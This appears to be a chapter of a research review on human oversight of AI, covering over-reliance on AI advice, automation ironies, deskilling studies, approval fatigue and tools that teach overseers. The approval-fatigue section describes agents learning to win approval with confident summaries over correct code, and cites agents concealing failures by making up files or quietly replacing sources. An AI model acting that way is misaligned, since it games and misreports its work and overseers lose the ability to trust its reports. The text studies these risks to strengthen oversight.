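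Other experiments show people using language models more critically. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and they followed only about 30% of its wrong diagnoses. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses followed the top one between 63% and 80% of the time when it was wrong.

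This seems to contradict Jain and colleagues' finding that reasoning and verdicts harmed raters. The results may differ because a radiologist can compare each step with the scan and with years of training, whereas an online rater may know nothing about the subject of the sentence. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it produced a list (65% for its first choice), so some of the benefit may have come from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the versions were right or all were wrong, the step-by-step group had no significant advantage, though this comparison excluded the cases where the advice had differed most.

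*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. Even on problems GPT-4o couldn't solve by itself, people did better with it than without it. The paper attributes this to people questioning the model and checking for errors rather than passively accepting its answers. The more careful of the two code reviewers works this way, which requires a tool the reviewer can question, not just a list of flags.

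Evidence from real workplaces is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. The trial provides little evidence about whether they would have caught a serious mistake, because it did not include any planted mistakes.

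Shaw and Nave also tested whether people would defer less if they had more reason to be careful. In their third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which it was faulty, compared with 30.7%. But the money and feedback also helped people without the chatbot, raising the share of puzzles they solved from 42.4% to 64.2%. Among participants given money and feedback, those with faulty advice therefore still scored about 19 points lower than those without the chatbot, a larger gap than the 12 points among the others.

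The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Jain and colleagues' bonus, which depended on a rater's accuracy over many sentences, did not reduce over-reliance, so the feedback on each answer may have mattered more. Overseers rarely get such feedback. A reviewer who approves faulty code may hear about it months later or not at all, and until then every approval looks like a success. A company can give immediate feedback only on faults it already knows about, which is another reason to plant faults in the work being reviewed.

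## What long use does to attention and skill

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, but a reviewer may use the same AI critic for years. Over that time, the reviewer's attention may drift because the critic is usually right, and their skill may fade because the critic now does the work that maintained it. Engineers encountered both problems in factories and cockpits long before anyone used AI to review code.

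### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator monitors it. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

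People are bad at monitoring. According to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can watch instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. To keep operators attentive, some plants made them write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

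Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge what the computer does. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person, working faster and weighing more factors. The operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task", since if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to assess the results.

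Taking over is also difficult because an emergency usually calls for more skill than normal running, and the operator may be out of practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions. Someone out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then can't tell whether the readings are swinging because of the original fault or their own clumsiness. They also find it harder to recall knowledge of the process that they rarely use, and they don't know what the process has been doing lately. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, which nobody can do before an emergency.

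A company may not notice any of this for years. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day were run by former manual operators, using skills their successors would never have the chance to acquire. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Code review differs from this because a reviewer usually has minutes or hours to decide, not seconds, and can reread what the agent did. The half-hour limit also applies when very little happens, whereas an agent at the limit of its abilities gets half its tasks wrong, which should keep a reviewer alert. But the same agent might get only one easy task in a hundred wrong. As agents improve, more tasks become easy for them, and the reviewer's job becomes more like the plant operator's.

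### Out of the loop

Situation awareness means noticing what matters in a situation, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. A reviewer with situation awareness knows what a coding agent is trying to do, what it has changed so far, and which files it will probably change next. This is different from skill, because an expert who has just come back from holiday may have no situation awareness.

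In a 1995 experiment, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices, until the system failed. Those with poorer situation awareness then took longer to decide for themselves. The amount of control people had kept while the system was working strongly affected their awareness. The researchers attributed this mainly to a shift from actively working with information to passively receiving it. The participants can hardly have lost a skill in one laboratory session, so being out of the loop can slow people down even when their abilities are intact.

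Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it worked more independently or took over later stages of a task, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. More automation went with better results when everything worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1), but with worse results when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). It also went with poorer situation awareness (−0.29). Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have further to fall.

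The fall was steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Only two of the six experiments that covered this change measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure is much less reliable than it looks. If it holds, it would be a good reason for an AI critic to present evidence and leave the verdict to the reviewer.

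Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using such experiments to predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system, because these systems are essentially unpredictable. Also, most participants were students doing simplified tasks. The direction of the effect seems believable for real workplaces, but its size does not.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots are a better test of long use. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours' experience, about three quarters of it in planes with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use, and in one part made them navigate by radio beacons without the navigation computer. The researchers also secretly disabled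 the system that warns of faulty instruments and then made instruments fail.

The pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. Yet when they approached the airport area without either, they strayed from their assigned course only once in 48 opportunities.

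The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. None of them had kept practising navigation by radio beacon. When they navigated by beacon, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight 20.0% of the time, compared with 6.9% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse on the cognitive tasks.

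Casner and colleagues conclude that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. Airlines expect crews to supervise actively, for example by making their own rough calculation when the computer works out a new point at which to begin the descent. A code reviewer who works out why the critic flagged a line does much the same. If Casner and colleagues are right, that reviewer's skills would last longer than those of a reviewer who waits for the flags to clear, even though both use the critic every day.

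The study doesn't establish this, because weaker navigators may be more inclined to let their minds wander. Casner and colleagues also tested the pilots only once, so they inferred the loss of skill from the pilots' earlier training. In the older study they set out to follow up, Mengelkoch and colleagues did test the same pilots twice, first when they had been trained to proficiency and again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Judging an AI's work relies almost entirely on cognitive skills, so overseers have more reason than pilots to worry about losing their skills.

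### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI itself erodes skill comes from colonoscopies in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

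At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, as part of a trial in which the system was on some days and off others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after the system arrived. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had been practising for almost 28 years on average.

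| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four clinics. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

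The trial randomised whether the AI was on or off, but not whether a colonoscopy took place before or after AI arrived, and it had no comparison clinics without AI. It was therefore not an experiment on deskilling, and something else that changed that winter could have caused the decline.

The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, mostly because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the clinics used the freed capacity to see people on their waiting lists. Doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas, and the study has no record of how long these doctors spent looking. But the study included only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the additional ones may have replaced screening work, and the doctors' total workload may not have risen.

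The two groups of patients may also have differed. Their median age was 59 after the clinics introduced AI, compared with 62 before, and older people have more adenomas. But more of the later patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate. The adjustment for age only distinguished patients under 60 from those 60 or older, so it could have missed smaller age differences. The clinics also hadn't recorded why more than a third of the patients needed a colonoscopy.

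Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. Regression to the mean might explain why some clinics' rates fell further than others, but it doesn't explain why the average fell, unless all four clinics had unusually high rates that autumn.

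The most puzzling result is that with the AI on, the doctors detected adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is lower than their own unaided rate a few months earlier. An earlier trial found that this system raised detection by about a fifth, so they should have reached about 34% if they had kept their skill and their patients had been similar. Either they had become worse even with the AI on, or something that affected days both with and without it, such as the mix of patients, had made adenomas rarer or harder to find. Raising their later unaided rate of 22.4% by a fifth gives about 27%, close to their rate with the AI. That fits the second explanation well but doesn't rule out the first.

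If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than "deskilled". They did almost as many colonoscopies without AI as before, so they weren't short of practice, and people don't usually lose a skill in three months after 28 years of using it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. A lapse in attention would be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it would be just as bad for patients until it was reversed.

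Okumura and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after following doctors at one centre for three years, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary from October 2025. AI was available in half of the examination rooms, and the researchers compared more than 4,700 matched cases. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. Those who had started with rates of at least 25% improved, while the others stayed about the same. Some of the researchers had helped develop the AI, and good doctors might have improved over three years without it. But the study ran much longer than the Polish one, and it makes a general loss of skill from this kind of AI look less likely. The commentary suggests that the Polish decline occurred especially among less experienced doctors, but that can't explain the disagreement, because all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

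Research in 2026 hasn't settled whether long use of AI weakens unaided skill. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for US veterans. Doctors with AI found more adenomas whatever their level of skill, but this result measures accuracy with AI, which could rise while accuracy without it fell. Yuichi Mori, a researcher on the Polish study, says in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

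Lenharo also describes a clearer case of forgetting. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several of their routine tasks. Unlike the Polish doctors, they had stopped doing the work themselves. Beginners who learn a skill with AI face a separate problem, since they have no existing skill to forget.

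### Approval fatigue

An overseer of AI agents has more to do than the operator of a quiet plant. An agent may ask for permission to run a command, edit a file or open a web page, and then ask again a minute later. Approval fatigue occurs when people get so many of these requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to such agents. They argue that an overseer has to follow a stream of plans, actions and explanations too long and fast to read properly. People cope with shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They lose track of what the agent is doing, and they get worse at demanding thinking because they do less of it themselves.

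They then describe a feedback loop that can arise without any developer intending it. Developers train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users respond. If tired overseers approve whatever reads well, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These make it even easier to approve without thinking, which makes the next round of feedback worse.

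In a hypothetical example, an alert reviewer approves 85% of sound changes and 35% of faulty ones. An agent trained on these approvals raises its chance of approval by 50 percentage points when it gets the code right. A tired reviewer approves 88% of sound changes and 80% of faulty ones, so getting the code right adds only eight points. If a more confident summary raises the tired reviewer's approval rate by ten points, the agent gains more from writing confident summaries than from writing correct code.

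Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi add that agents could learn which failures people tend to miss. They cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by making up files or quietly replacing a source they couldn't get. The research shows that agents sometimes conceal failures, but not that they have learned what a particular overseer fails to check.

The paper argues for a position and contains no new data. Other research supports several steps in its argument: users trust flattering models more, experienced developers use the shortcuts described above, and automation can leave people out of the loop. But nobody has followed a group of overseers for long enough to show that supervising agents makes them worse at it. The evidence on skill comes from research on other activities, including the disputed Polish study and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who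 wrote essays with a language model. No one has shown that careless approvals have already made a real agent worse either, so Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi are right to call the feedback loop "potential". Developers could also break it by not training on approvals, or by giving more weight to signals that don't depend on the overseer's mood, such as whether a later test found a fault.

### Three objections

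Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They also point to the growing number of people who report trouble staying attentive, and argue that agents are improving too quickly for anyone to adapt. The first reply is persuasive about how hard the work is, but it doesn't show lasting damage. Self-reports don't show this either. The doctors whom Okumura and colleagues followed seem to have adapted well, although their AI changed far less than coding agents do.

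Other critics say that better explanations and records of what agents do will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are improvements to tools. But they think explanations are of little use to someone too tired to read them, and can make people trust an agent too much. An interface also can't fix a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. This seems right, and the experiments on advice in the previous section support it. In those experiments, the fullest explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

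The most ambitious objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with human intentions. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated this, and that regulations require oversight now. They add that developers can't rely on the preferences of worn-out people to train aligned systems unless someone checks those people's approvals against an independent measure. Developers increasingly replace human feedback with AI feedback, which Mitchell and colleagues think further weakens people's ability to correct AI systems. But it would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, because a model that learns less from people's approvals gets less reward from their tiredness.

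### Three months of overseeing a tutor

Hardly anyone has observed overseers at work for months. But in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant during a three-month statistics course with 159 students. Each tutor read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and wrote feedback on its behaviour. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

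The tutors found the work manageable but "tedious" and "like a chore", and they brought it up less and less in their meetings. Above all, they couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. People normally feel more competent as they practise, but only one tutor's answers showed this between the fifth and ninth weeks.

In week nine, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations to find the interesting ones, save some for later, share them with each other, receive comments on their own feedback and message students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

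Tutors liked the filter and the chance to share conversations. Afterwards, all but one rated their sense of mastery higher. But they still didn't know whether their continuing feedback mattered, because the researchers had revised the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that overseers need to see their interventions change something, and that interface design can't substitute for this.

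The study had eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common these reactions are. It also didn't measure whether the tutors caught the assistant's mistakes, so it doesn't show that bored tutors were worse overseers. But it does make this plausible, since a tutor who believes that nobody uses their feedback has little reason to read the sixth conversation carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues adopt the view that an effective overseer needs control over their own attention and the motivation to do the job properly, as well as power and knowledge.

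Tutors used the filter to find the most stimulating conversations, but serious mistakes may well be in the dull ones. A company that gave its reviewers a similar filter could assign part of each week's work at random and let them choose the rest.

### What might preserve attention and skill

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 countermeasures, most of them from research on other kinds of automation and a few of their own. Very few of the countermeasures have been tested over months with people who oversee AI, and Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

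Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's has the most direct evidence behind it because it is a form of cognitive forcing, but the results were mixed and came from tests of single decisions. Over several months, a reviewer might learn to enter a quick guess just to see the critic's answer. But the practice also leaves a record of the reviewer's unaided accuracy, so the company can see, without taking the critic away, whether first verdicts get worse from one quarter to the next. The record will understate reviewers' skill if they make less effort when they know the critic's answer is coming.

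Regular practice without the tool is the most obvious remedy for fading skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Some operators evidently wanted this. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Aviation rules require a minimum of practice, and pilots who haven't flown for six months may not fly on instruments alone. The evidence on pilots supports frequent practice of cognitive skills in particular, but it doesn't establish how many hours a month a code reviewer would need. Bainbridge also warned that practising known faults doesn't prepare anyone for unknown ones, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies.

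Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. Doctors in both colonoscopy studies worked with AI some of the time and without it the rest, so the studies were unplanned tests of the second kind of rotation. Detection without AI fell in one study but not in the other. Alternating may help, but it can't guarantee that people stay as attentive on the days without AI. Rotating between tasks and taking breaks should at least help people stay vigilant, because attention fails quickly when little happens.

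Planted errors can measure a reviewer's attention directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs that are easier to track, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less often. But a reviewer might disagree less because the agent has improved, which wouldn't explain missing a planted error.

A company would need many planted faults to detect a decline. If a reviewer went from catching 80% of them to catching 60%, the company would need about 80 planted faults from before the decline and 80 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. At one a day, each set would take 16 weeks, and if the reviewer handles ten changes a day, a tenth of the work would be fake. Pooling the results of several reviewers would be quicker, but the company couldn't tell which of them had stopped paying attention.

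Bainbridge thought that making a computer fail more often on purpose was a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made all the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work. This is a risk if a company plants wrong verdicts from the critic. It matters less for faults planted in the agent's code, where some distrust is desirable. In either case, the company can tell the reviewer right after each decision that the fault was planted. The reviewer then knows not to blame the tool, and gets the prompt feedback that the tutors did not get.

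Role separation means the person who oversees an AI's work shouldn't benefit from its approval. A programmer with a deadline has a reason to approve the agent's code that a reviewer from another team lacks. Mitchell and colleagues cite no test of this in AI oversight, though the reasoning is familiar from auditing. Role separation can conflict with keeping up skills, because a person who only reviews never practises the work under review. A company could avoid this by having its reviewers write code for one project, partly without AI, and review the agents' code for another.

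## Tools that leave the overseer more capable

Writing some code without AI may keep a reviewer's skills from fading, but it doesn't use what the AI could teach. A critic that explains why a line of code is faulty might also train the reviewer to spot similar lines. The reviewer would then be more accurate without help, and the company would get some of the benefit of a month of training from a tool it bought for another purpose. Hardly anyone has tested this with overseers, so most of the evidence comes from people learning something new.

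### Hints and answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. The trial covered four 90-minute maths sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils practised problems and then took an exam without AI. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest used GPT Tutor, which drew on material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

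| Compared with pupils who never had AI | Practice, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

In this trial, aided accuracy (practice scores) was almost unrelated to unaided accuracy (exam scores). GPT Tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores, yet they learned no more than pupils with a textbook. The trial therefore shows that a better design can prevent most of the harm, but not that AI leaves people more capable. It also can't separate the effects of the hints and the teachers' material, because GPT Tutor had both.

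Pupils who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. A company therefore can't rely only on asking reviewers whether its AI critic is teaching them anything.

A smaller experiment did find a gain. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people algebra or statistics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Only the people who got ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those who got no help, though the difference between the two kinds of hints was not significant. A group with no help is easier to outperform than the comparison group in the Turkish trial, which had textbooks and notes.

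AI can also affect how long people keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI, but afterwards they did worse alone and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers. Losing persistence could harm an overseer more than forgetting a fact, because finding a subtle fault often means continuing to search after the first twenty minutes have turned up nothing.

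### Six ways to use a coding assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied something closer to code review. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and could use written instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write both programs in full if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood Trio's main ideas, could tell what a piece of code did, and could find the fault in code that didn't work.

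Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Using AI did not significantly reduce the average time taken, although four of the 26 programmers without it did not finish the second program, while everyone with it did.

The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a code reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more errors (typically three, compared with one) and had to work out what had gone wrong. They hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this result is less certain than the overall gap, but their explanation is plausible because an assistant that prevents errors also gives programmers less practice at tracking them down.

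They then watched recordings of the programmers with AI and sorted them by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
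| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 33%. So those who used the AI to understand the library did about as well as people who had no AI. They learned what they would have learned anyway, without taking much longer, but there is little sign that they learned more.

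The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scores may partly reflect better programmers. Still, the two people in the top row also let the AI write their code, and they differed from the people who delegated everything mainly in what they asked next. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so effort seems to help only if it goes into understanding.

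People who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors had the lowest scores and the slowest times. A reviewer who passes a critic's flags back to the coding agent until the flags clear is doing much the same thing.

All of this happened within about an hour, and people had to ask the assistant questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do the whole task to be worse for learning, since the person has to do even less.

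### Gains that last at work

Employers seldom take a tool away to see what their staff can still do, so evidence from workplaces is limited. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites two exceptions. In one, an AI assistant for call-centre staff broke down, and the people who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. This looks like real learning, though the gain was in speed at a fairly routine job.

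The other exception is a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. When the lawyers later did a task without AI, senior lawyers who had used AI during the experiment outperformed those who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. The researchers took this to mean that AI had sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others. If they are right, an average over all reviewers could hide that a tool helps some of them learn and holds others back.

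Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for its likely traces, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick repairs. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger traces gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. But among recent users who had qualified for an elite contest that bans AI, those whose practice shifted more towards this pattern did better in it. Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI select people who use AI to learn. He may be right, but talented programmers who improve will also solve more problems at the first attempt, with or without AI.

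Developers often report learning when they use AI. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% said they had taken on work that was previously beyond them. Some said they had learned new skills with AI. Because the Turkish pupils' optimism was misplaced, it would be worth testing those skills without the AI.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

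In all these cases, people learned things that a human teacher could have taught them, but an overseer of very capable AI might need to learn things that no human knows yet. Chess is a good test of whether people can do this, because programs have long outplayed them. According to research that Yao cites, training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, but mostly among weaker players. Ratings at world-champion level stayed flat.

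In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach those players. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had shown that the network represents many human chess concepts, although it never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have.

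As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. One layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 of them. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in these numbers. Such a direction is itself a list of numbers, *v*. Multiplying each activation by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They found and filtered concepts in five steps:

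1. **Pick positions.** They took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Ideas that matter there are probably ones that AlphaZero learned late.
2. **Compare plans.** For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search rated best and a sequence that it rated worse. They recorded the activations after each move *t*, written *z⁺ₜ* for the better plan and *z⁻ₜ* for the worse one.
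3. **Find a direction.** They searched for the simplest *v* that gives the better plan the higher score throughout.
4. **Test whether it can be taught.** They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind.
5. **Test whether it is new.** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct *v* more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in grandmasters' games.

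In symbols, the third step is

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, subject to *v* · *z⁺ₜ* ≥ *v* · *z⁻ₜ* for every *t*.

Keeping the sum small pushes most of the numbers in *v* to zero, so each concept depends on few activations. (As stated, the inequality allows a *v* of all zeros, so a working version has to require some margin between the scores.) The inequality is reversed for plans that succeed by avoiding something, such as losing a piece.

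The fourth step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fifth removed 27.1% of the rest, which would leave about 17 of every 1,000. The test for newness compares AlphaZero's games with games that people have played, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but rarely get the chance to use it.

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper. All four have held world championship titles. Each first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

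In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero attacked with the bishop first, provoking a pawn move, and only then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakens the opponent's king, which in one continuation justifies giving up the queen four moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and found AlphaZero's move in none of the four positions for this concept before the lesson and in two of four new ones afterwards.

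| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error, which measures how much chance affects an average, seems too small. If each concept counts once, the results for the 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain may well be real but is much less certain than the paper suggests.

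The study also had no control group. Schut and colleagues assigned positions to the two tests at random, which guards against making the second test easier on purpose, but with so few positions it could have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned only to expect a strange-looking move. The researchers mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. They did run this comparison with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned far more from positions that illustrated the concept than from random ones.

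This is still a remarkable proof of concept. Some of the best players in the world apparently learned ideas from a machine through a few dozen positions, without any explanation, and applied them to positions they hadn't seen. Applying ideas to new positions is transfer, the hardest of the four measurements for a tool to improve.

The study is less encouraging as a model for oversight, because a grandmaster's answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That standard makes sense in chess, where AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning. But an overseer has to notice when the AI is wrong, and learning to think more like the AI could make that harder.

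### Models that explain themselves

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can talk. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose having a model teach people about itself. Interpretability is the study of how AI models work inside. Researchers usually inspect a model's activations, much as Schut and colleagues did. In agentic interpretability, a model holds a long conversation with a person, keeps track of what they know and where they are confused, and offers explanations, without being asked, that help them predict and understand the model.

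The idea is to teach people what is just beyond their present ability, a range the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development. Kim and colleagues imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. It would choose puzzles to suit that player and answer the player's questions. The grandmasters got the same kind of lesson regardless of what they found difficult, and couldn't ask why AlphaZero had rejected their moves.

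A code reviewer could use a coding agent this way, asking why it stored passwords as it did and what would break if it had stored them differently. But the agent would be choosing what to teach about its own work. Kim and colleagues warn that their approach may miss important behaviour in a model that is trying to mislead people, and that inspecting a model's internals may suit high-stakes safety work better. They want researchers to develop their approach now, while most models are still cooperative.

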